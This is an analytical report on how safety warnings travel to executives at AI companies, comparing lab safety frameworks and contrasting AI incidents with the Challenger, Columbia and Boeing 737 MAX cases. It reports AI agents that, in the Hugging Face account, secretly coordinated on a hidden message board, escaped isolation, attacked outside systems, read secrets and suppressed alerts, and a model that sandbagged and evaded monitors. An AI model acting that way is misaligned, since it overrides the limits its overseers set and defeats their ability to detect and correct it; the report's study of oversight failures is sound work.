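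One governance criterion covers whether a company collects risk data and reports it to senior management and the board. The governance total combines this with criteria on decision-making, audit, risk culture and transparency, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a company has no such reports. Companies were also scored on whether they describe a senior executive responsible for risk. Without one, an engineer with a concern may not know who is obliged to hear it. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each. The median was 0%. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this executive the Responsible Scaling Officer.

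Google DeepMind's framework covers many risks but leaves the decision process vague. It was the only one to cover all four of the study's suggested areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and AI that does AI research. But it relied more heavily than Meta's on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Readers can't tell from this who would decide that an update is necessary. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use such language even for pausing development and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

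The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives less detail on what the company would do about a risk, and its 5% score for treating risks is the lowest of the 12. It is better at describing how harm might come about, with concrete scenarios that most of its rivals' frameworks lack. An early draft also set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Drafts often change, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI dropped them because of Grok 4. The company also released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

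The scores have several limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so the scores don't show whether companies follow them or have good internal reporting that the documents leave out. They also checked whether a commitment exists rather than whether it would work, so a company could get credit for a threshold that is far too high. The standard is deliberately demanding, because it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall, though readers can check for favouritism because the reasons for each score are published.

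Different methods rank the companies differently. Meta scored 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of evidence, gave them 5% and 20%. Small differences between companies in this study mean little because it rewards explicit wording. Its Anthropic score is also out of date, since it covers version 2.2 of a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

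Many frameworks also let companies take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lead companies to weaken their standards together. An executive who is fully informed about their own model could also follow such a framework and still go ahead because of a rival, which fits the view that executives are informed and undeterred.

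### Models that staff use before any release

Companies write many of their safety reports shortly before releasing a model, when their own engineers may have been using it for months. In an April 2025 review, Stix and colleagues concluded that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", although they acknowledged that outsiders know little about it. They proposed that companies write a system card before internal use begins, restrict access to staff who need the model, and set up a team to monitor its use under a separate oversight board.

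OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to test an agent that only its staff will use if the agent is a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". But somebody has to judge how capable the agent is before deciding whether the tests are necessary. The advisory group settles unclear cases if someone raises them. The requirements also vary by danger. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, while a model rated High in biology needs protection against misuse only before external release.

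The *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A heavily used internal model could therefore fall outside much of the process that produces its reports.

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large reinforcement-learning runs, and did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer on call apparently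 doesn't have to convince an executive first, so the warning skips several layers where it could be lost.

The company also introduced an alignment test that can block Astra and similar models from internal use. Its November 2026 account of how it manages risk lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the main protections at this stage. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework for documenting safety during training, which could give executives a written assessment well before release.

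These protections depend on the monitors, which can fail. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to misbehave. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three levels for loss of control, and a model at the second level can, among other things, "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory and doesn't define "reliably", so staff who know that Astra sometimes evades the monitors have no agreed rate of evasion at which to report that it has reached the second level.

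## Case reports from AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Incidents give some idea of how far warnings get. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff noticed. Evidence on the other cases comes from emails that journalists have read, documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and people who took opposite sides in a dispute.

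### What OpenAI staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and only a few of its staff used. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the test would show everything the models could do.

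The problem began during training in May, when agents started leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI calls this the message board. The board became more useful to them during the later hacking test, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks and the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates when staff noticed something wrong.

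| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report doesn't say |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws |
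| 7 July | Nothing new | Hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Staff had learned that an attacker had broken into Hugging Face | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | They began stopping the hacking tests |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored included Hugging Face credentials | They contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

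The leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But one team at the company had seen it in late May, and responders had traced an alert to it eight days before the incident. This information did not reach the leaders, which could have happened without anyone hiding it.

The missing information would probably have mattered. The leaders knew that someone had broken into a piece of software, so they repaired it, which also happened to wipe the message board. But the agents had been using the board since their training, and by 8 July they had built another by a different method. A leader who knew about the first board would have had reason to ask, before the tests resumed, whether the problem lay in the model.

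OpenAI did report the flaw quickly to JFrog, the company that makes the software. It did so on 6 July, a day after discovering how badly the service had been compromised. Security teams have a well-established routine for reporting flaws to manufacturers, but OpenAI apparently had no equivalent for telling its own leaders that agents had begun to coordinate. It has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident.

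The advice of 27 June is harder to classify. If the on-call staff understood what the agents were doing and had the authority to stop the test, they failed to act. But agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so the staff may have seen what the agents were doing without understanding its significance, and thought the test was working as intended. Either way, if nobody told the executives, it would be a transmission failure from their point of view.

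OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger, lacked the authority to stop the test, or felt pressure to keep it running.

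Press accounts have sometimes oversimplified events. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. According to OpenAI, the advice to let a test continue came a month after that sighting, and different people may have been responsible. This matters because one person who saw an escape and ignored it would be more culpable than two groups who each saw part of the problem.

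Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem* argues that the problem was "not that hidden", because agents probed their surroundings and communicated more and more often during training. But OpenAI measured those trends after the attack, with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the attack. Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many turned out to be harmless.

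METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. In August they reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI similarly found that most of the agents already had the right answer and kept going because they thought the scoring required more.

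Anyone who had looked at the board in July would almost certainly have noticed that much traffic. But OpenAI was concentrating its monitoring on other work at the time, so most of the messages went undetected. The failure to pass information on concerned only the few sightings that staff did make.

### What the executives knew

OpenAI's account contains no sign that executives knew about the message board before the attack. Altman said at a conference in November that he learned how serious the incident was from a message by a security team member who had never seen anything like it in their career (Infobae, *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado*, 2026). That warning seems to have reached him unsoftened, but only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

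In this account, the people who knew were on-call staff and one unnamed team, which suits the executives. OpenAI also prepared the report when litigation was likely, and retained outside lawyers for the response. In the report's favour, OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to validate the key findings and published several facts that embarrass the company, including the advice of 27 June.

The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, however, its own security tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day. In both accounts, OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. They differ on whether its monitoring would have uncovered the problem without help. This is unclear because the staff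 made the connection partly by comparing credentials with Hugging Face.

Altman defended the company's general approach at the same conference. He argued that some risks appear only in real-world use, so developers have to release systems gradually and learn from the results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described building a system to completion without any real-world use as the scariest possible world. The argument doesn't fit this incident well, because the main model was never meant for release and OpenAI could have learned about its behaviour from the message board in May.

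### The escalation rules OpenAI wrote afterwards

OpenAI has made several changes since the attack, including a 30-minute rule under which staff pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alarm is false. The company also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

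On 27 June, the test continued even though the responders knew the alert was genuine. Under the new rule, a genuine alert would be enough to pause the test if it was severe. The rule might still not have applied that day, because the tool had flagged a scan of the internal network, which may not count as severe.

Its effect is easier to estimate for 19 July. The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 (UTC), and responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, starting at about 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems. A pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before they started. But the staff did not immediately connect the alert with the hacking tests, so they might not have known what to pause.

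An AI agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to the package service and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes.

The company is writing a broader protocol for behaviour that staff or monitors notice. It will list the kinds of behaviour that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and name the teams that must take part. It will also specify who can pause an activity, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Under such a protocol, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it, and someone would have had to approve the restart on 7 July, although the protocol can't ensure that whoever approves a restart asks the right questions.

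OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the monitoring should do well on an incident its designers have just studied, and the next one may look different. According to the Associated Press, the Attorney General also noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The 30-minute deadline for a decision would not apply if an agent suppressed the alert.

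### Two employees who warned top executives

A New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that, months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

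This looks like a failure to act. The executives received the warning, and in their reply they referred to the release schedule and expressed no doubt about what the employees meant. If the report is accurate, it is some of the best evidence that executives know enough and go ahead anyway.

It may also help explain the detection failure that followed. The employees had warned about a lack of monitoring during tests, and the agents later built their message board in research runs that OpenAI barely monitored. But the employees did not tell the executives that agents were already escaping, and may not have known.

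Much of the evidence is stronger than most anonymous testimony because the reporters saw the messages. The full text, which DT Next also published, names neither the employees nor the executives who replied. Readers also can't see the whole exchange, so they can't check whether the executives gave other reasons or asked for more information. The claim that no new security measures followed rests on the employees' word.

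Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took security reports seriously and had internal channels for raising safety concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. His remarks, as printed, do not dispute the emails. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

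These cases are also hard to interpret because reporters went looking for ignored warnings after something had gone wrong. Suppose executives receive 50 warnings in a year and reject 40, one of which precedes an incident. Reporters will find that one, and they should publish it. But readers who don't know about the other 39 can't tell whether the executives were reckless or had good reasons for rejecting most of the warnings.

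Employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A warning emailed to executives could therefore have reached one with the power to act on it without reaching Altman, the chief executive.

Reuters has reported similar complaints. Five people told the agency that security worries had reached OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Most of these worries concerned theft and leaks, for instance because too many employees could read internal documents. One worry, closer to the Hugging Face case, was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects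 in separate systems with restricted access and periodically checks the security of its internal tools. The two news reports may not be independent, because both organisations protect their sources and some of the same people may have spoken to both.

Outsiders who reported security flaws also had mixed experiences. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs. The report sat in the official channel until one of the foundation's researchers, Patrick Wardle, directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who got it to the right engineers. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers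 raised.

Wardle's experience suggests that the people at OpenAI were more responsive than the channel, so someone without friends at the company might have waited much longer. A warning about how an AI model might behave in future would be harder to prove than these flaws in ordinary software, which a researcher can demonstrate on the spot.

### How long outsiders waited

The same companies have to decide when to notify people harmed by their models. The delays can be long, and most of the delay may occur before anyone at the company notices the harm.

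| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | Notice outside the company | From event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flaw in JFrog's software | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July, to JFrog | 10 days |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | 83 days |
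| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July, to the public | Up to about four months |
| Meta: breach during testing | Before a model's release | By 26 August | By 26 August, to the public | Unclear |
| Google: breach during testing | Before 29 September | By 29 September | By 29 September, to the public | Unclear |

Anthropic's dates come from Anadolu Agency, which reported in July that the company's models had breached the three organisations during misconfigured tests. The Times reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. If so, the companies failed to detect the attacks, at least at the time. Public disclosure dates don't show how quickly the news then reached each company's executives.

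The Medicare case is unusual because the recipient's side is also public. Australia's government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November 2026, after a request from a senator. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, used them to compile a timeline.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company notified Services Australia 29 days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

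The notification was an email about a "security vulnerability". OpenAI sent it at 2.42am to an inbox for tips from the public. The text explained that one of OpenAI's models had used the flaw, but staff skimming the inbox might easily have taken it for a routine report. The agency's security team found it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later.

It then moved up through the government one layer at a time:

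- On 14 September, the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, told some other executives about "a potential vulnerability".
- On 15 September, his team confirmed the flaw, escalated the incident with a "low" impact rating, and took the portal offline.
- On 17 September, he briefed senior advisers to the minister, Katy Gallagher, who asked for an urgent meeting.
- On 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email, her office told the prime minister's office, and Australia's AI Safety Institute also heard.

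The agency rated the incident as low in impact, but the minister wanted to discuss it urgently. Both reactions make sense. The rating probably measured the value of what the agent took, which seems to have been small, but it didn't show that the incident was the first of its kind in Australia. An executive at an AI company who sees only a severity rating could also miss a new kind of danger.

The AI Safety Institute heard late because McDonald's team followed a procedure for cyber incidents that evidently did not include the institute, which was less than a year old. On the ninth day, an adviser in the minister's office asked McDonald whether the agency had involved the institute. He said it had not, because the team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach, and offered to involve it the following week. The adviser suggested contacting the institute soon because people would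 ask when it had been told.

OpenAI has since promised faster disclosure. According to news reports that the minister's staff discussed, by 18 September the company planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. By comparison, 29 days, or about 20 business days, passed between the record of the Medicare breach and the email. McDonald also wanted some control over publication, and told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

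Even 29 days may not be unusual for OpenAI, because many incidents are not public at all. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's announcement of the lawsuit, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and adds that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the state says that OpenAI has made only 27 of these incidents public. The others may be trivial or still under investigation.

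California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and notified the organisations affected. The 80 incidents are evidence of how often OpenAI's controls failed, but not of what its executives heard about them. If the case goes to trial, internal messages could show which executives knew about the incidents and when.

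### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told in 2023

Boards are even further from the tests than executives. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned as chief executive within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, explained the decision on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

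The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Altman told the board a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Toner, a director, asked for the document showing this and found that the panel had approved only one of them.

Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT began as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. On that account, its release did not seem important enough to need the board's attention. That was a reasonable view in November 2022, but it shows how much a board depends on executives to judge what is important.

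The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dispute for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products. These findings are compatible with Toner's main complaint, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive's reports without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

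Later testimony raised doubts about the directors' own information. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who voted as a director to dismiss Altman, gave a deposition in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He testified that much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

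On Toner's account, the chief executive failed to pass information to the board, possibly deliberately, while on Altman's, the two sides disagreed about how much a board needs to know. The public record is too limited to settle which account is right, because it consists mostly of statements by people whose reputations depend on the answer. Neither side disputes that the directors had few ways to get information except through the executives. When the directors bypassed the chief executive, they relied on a memo that was partly second-hand.

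### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. Internal tests had found a problem, researchers reported it, and the people in charge cancelled the release planned for October. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the three failures occurred.

The case is evidence against the strongest form of the rival view, that executives go ahead whatever they hear. But as with the August pause, the executives' incentives had changed along with their information. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models. California had opened a formal investigation that month. Another incident would have been far more damaging in September than in the spring, when the two employees sent their emails.

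The researchers' warning was also more specific, because they had test results for a particular model. The two employees had written about a general weakness in monitoring, which nobody had yet connected to any harm. OpenAI also had less to lose by holding the model back, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and still had a leading product to sell. Better monitoring in the spring, by contrast, might have delayed the models that the company was counting on.

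Successful warnings probably leave less of a public record than failed ones. If the researchers had raised their concerns before OpenAI planned a release date, the company could have changed the model without announcing anything, and journalists would have had no reason to ask.

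## Accident inquiries and litigation records in other industries

Outsiders have seen only fragments of what AI executives read before making decisions. When a space shuttle breaks up or an airliner crashes, investigators can demand the memos, slides and minutes, and question the people who wrote them. The inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia disasters and the lawsuits over the Boeing 737 MAX therefore give a much fuller account of what information reached senior managers.

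### What Challenger's launch officials didn't hear

NASA launched Challenger on the cold morning of 28 January 1986. A rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. They recommended against launching unless the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature at any previous launch. The forecast was far colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the engineers' reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. About half an hour later, they overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

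Jesse Moore, who made the final decision at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, heard nothing about the dispute because the Marshall managers considered it settled and did not pass it on. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

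The engineers' warning was also weaker than it could have been. The teleconference considered only the flights with damaged seals, and one of those had launched at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the connection with cold. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The engineers had the data but had not made this comparison, so even a complete report of the teleconference would not have given Moore the best argument for waiting.

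### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

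Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines, Marshall's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000. An executive who had asked only Rocketdyne's engineers would have got a figure more than 30 times lower than the estimate from NASA's own engineers at Marshall.

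The flight record could not show who was right in 1986. Even with a true risk of 1 in 100, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, which it did. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers who said 1 in 100 were much closer.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If they were protecting funding, passing the engineers' estimate upwards might have changed nothing.

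### Was the danger hidden?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed much of the commission's account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had suspected misconduct, but concluded from documents and interviews that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, analysed the damage, formally classified the risk as acceptable, and presented their reasoning in reviews before later launches. In what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, each decision made the next one easier, because a little more damage no longer seemed unusual.

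Feynman describes the same kind of reasoning. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. Feynman compares the seal to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

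Vaughan also explained why the dispute stopped at Marshall. NASA's procedures did not require managers to report a contractor's objection once the contractor had withdrawn it. NASA expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, and the Thiokol engineers knew their evidence about cold was incomplete. In Vaughan's view, the managers who rejected that evidence were applying the usual standard.

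The two accounts differ most on what Moore would have done with the information. The commission thought he would have delayed the launch. Vaughan's account gives reason to doubt this, because Moore would have heard the warning after NASA had officially accepted damaged seals for years. The commission itself found that an August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters had described the damage in enough detail to require repairs before the next flight, but NASA kept flying. In 1986, the House science committee concluded that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, not poor communication.

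Both accounts seem partly right. People at headquarters knew about the damaged seals and accepted them, which was a failure to act. The officials who approved the launch did not know that engineers had objected to flying in that day's cold. Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection suggests that a clear, sustained objection from the company might have stopped the launch. But if Vaughan is right, a rule requiring managers to report every objection would not have been enough, because the officials would also have needed to hear that a seal should never erode.

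### Columbia: a slide and three requests for images

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. The wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model based on earlier tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one of their slides and traced how its meaning was lost. The title referred to test data that indicated "conservatism", which sounds reassuring. The last line, in the smallest type, gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 for the piece in the tests. The tests were therefore weak evidence about an impact by foam 640 times as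 large. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

The mission's managers received even less information than the slide contained. The engineers briefed another NASA manager, who summarised their conclusions aloud at a meeting of the mission management team on 24 January. The summary included little of the uncertainty, and the team heard that the impact did not threaten the safety of the flight.

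Engineers could have reduced the uncertainty with pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The board identified three separate requests for them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the effort after she failed to find anyone with a formal requirement for the images, but she had not asked the engineers who were analysing the damage. Their managers told them to show a "mandatory" need, but they needed the images to find out how serious the damage was. The board pointed out that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

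Ham apparently also believed that little could be done about any damage, which made the images seem less useful. Without the images, nobody had a strong reason to investigate a rescue. The board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. An AI company could make the same mistake if its executives turned down further tests of a model because they assumed they could not delay its release.

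NASA had seen foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 shuttle missions for which it had images, and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. As in the near-miss experiments, people grew more comfortable with foam strikes because earlier ones had not destroyed a shuttle.

### What Boeing's board asked for and received

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that during a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

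Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and obtained more than 630,000 pages of company documents. The judge allowed their main claim to proceed (Zurn, 2021, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). According to Fortune (2021), she wrote that the board had failed to "make any good faith effort" to set up its own system for monitoring safety.

Before the 737 MAX crashes, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. When the directors approved the plane in August 2011, they asked about engines, schedules and contract penalties. Three people who were there said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. Employees could report dangers to an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors.

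In July 2018, Boeing's test department wrote to senior executives that schedule pressure was eroding safety margins. The employee relations director forwarded the letter to the chief engineer but described it mainly as a request for better pay and benefits. An executive who relied on that description would have missed the safety warning.

After the first crash, the directors received more information but asked for little. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing each estimated that, without a software fix, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years on average. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first emailed the directors a week after the crash. He told them that the company believed the fleet was safe, in a half-page message that did not mention MCAS. None of his messages that Zurn describes contained the FAA's estimate.

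The directors also had a source outside the company, the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported on 12 November that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. One director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg the next day. Muilenburg told the board that the article was false, then invited the directors to an "optional" call, for which there are no minutes. His talking points explained MCAS and a planned fix, so directors who joined may have learned more than the emails suggest. At its two-day meeting in December, the board allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, 13 days before the second crash, it decided to delay any investigation of its own.

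Before the first crash, the directors lacked information partly because they had never asked for it. Afterwards, they knew enough to ask harder questions but did not. Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the aircraft after the first crash if it had known then what it knew later. But the company already had a risk estimate that warranted action, and when the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, he emailed a colleague to warn that the changes must not restrict deliveries. His email fits the view that executives often know enough about a risk and proceed anyway.

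No trial tested these facts. At that stage, Zurn had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, and she could assume that evidence helpful to the directors did not exist if Boeing had not produced it. The directors responded in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that she had ruled on a "partial record". She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue those claims itself. That reason does not bear on whether the officers were at fault.

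### More reports, then another accident

The shareholders and directors settled in November 2021. The settlement provided for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing and changes to how its board oversaw safety. The directors then discussed safety at every meeting. A new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 and received regular reports on defects, incidents and employees' concerns.

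On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair nearby rivets and had not put the bolts back. They had not recorded the removal, and nobody inspected the panel after they closed it.

Shareholders sued again, with 95 pages of allegations about warnings in the board's reports. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, in August 2026, finding that the reports described many general risks and what managers were doing about them, but contained no warning clear enough to make the directors' inaction a sign of bad faith.

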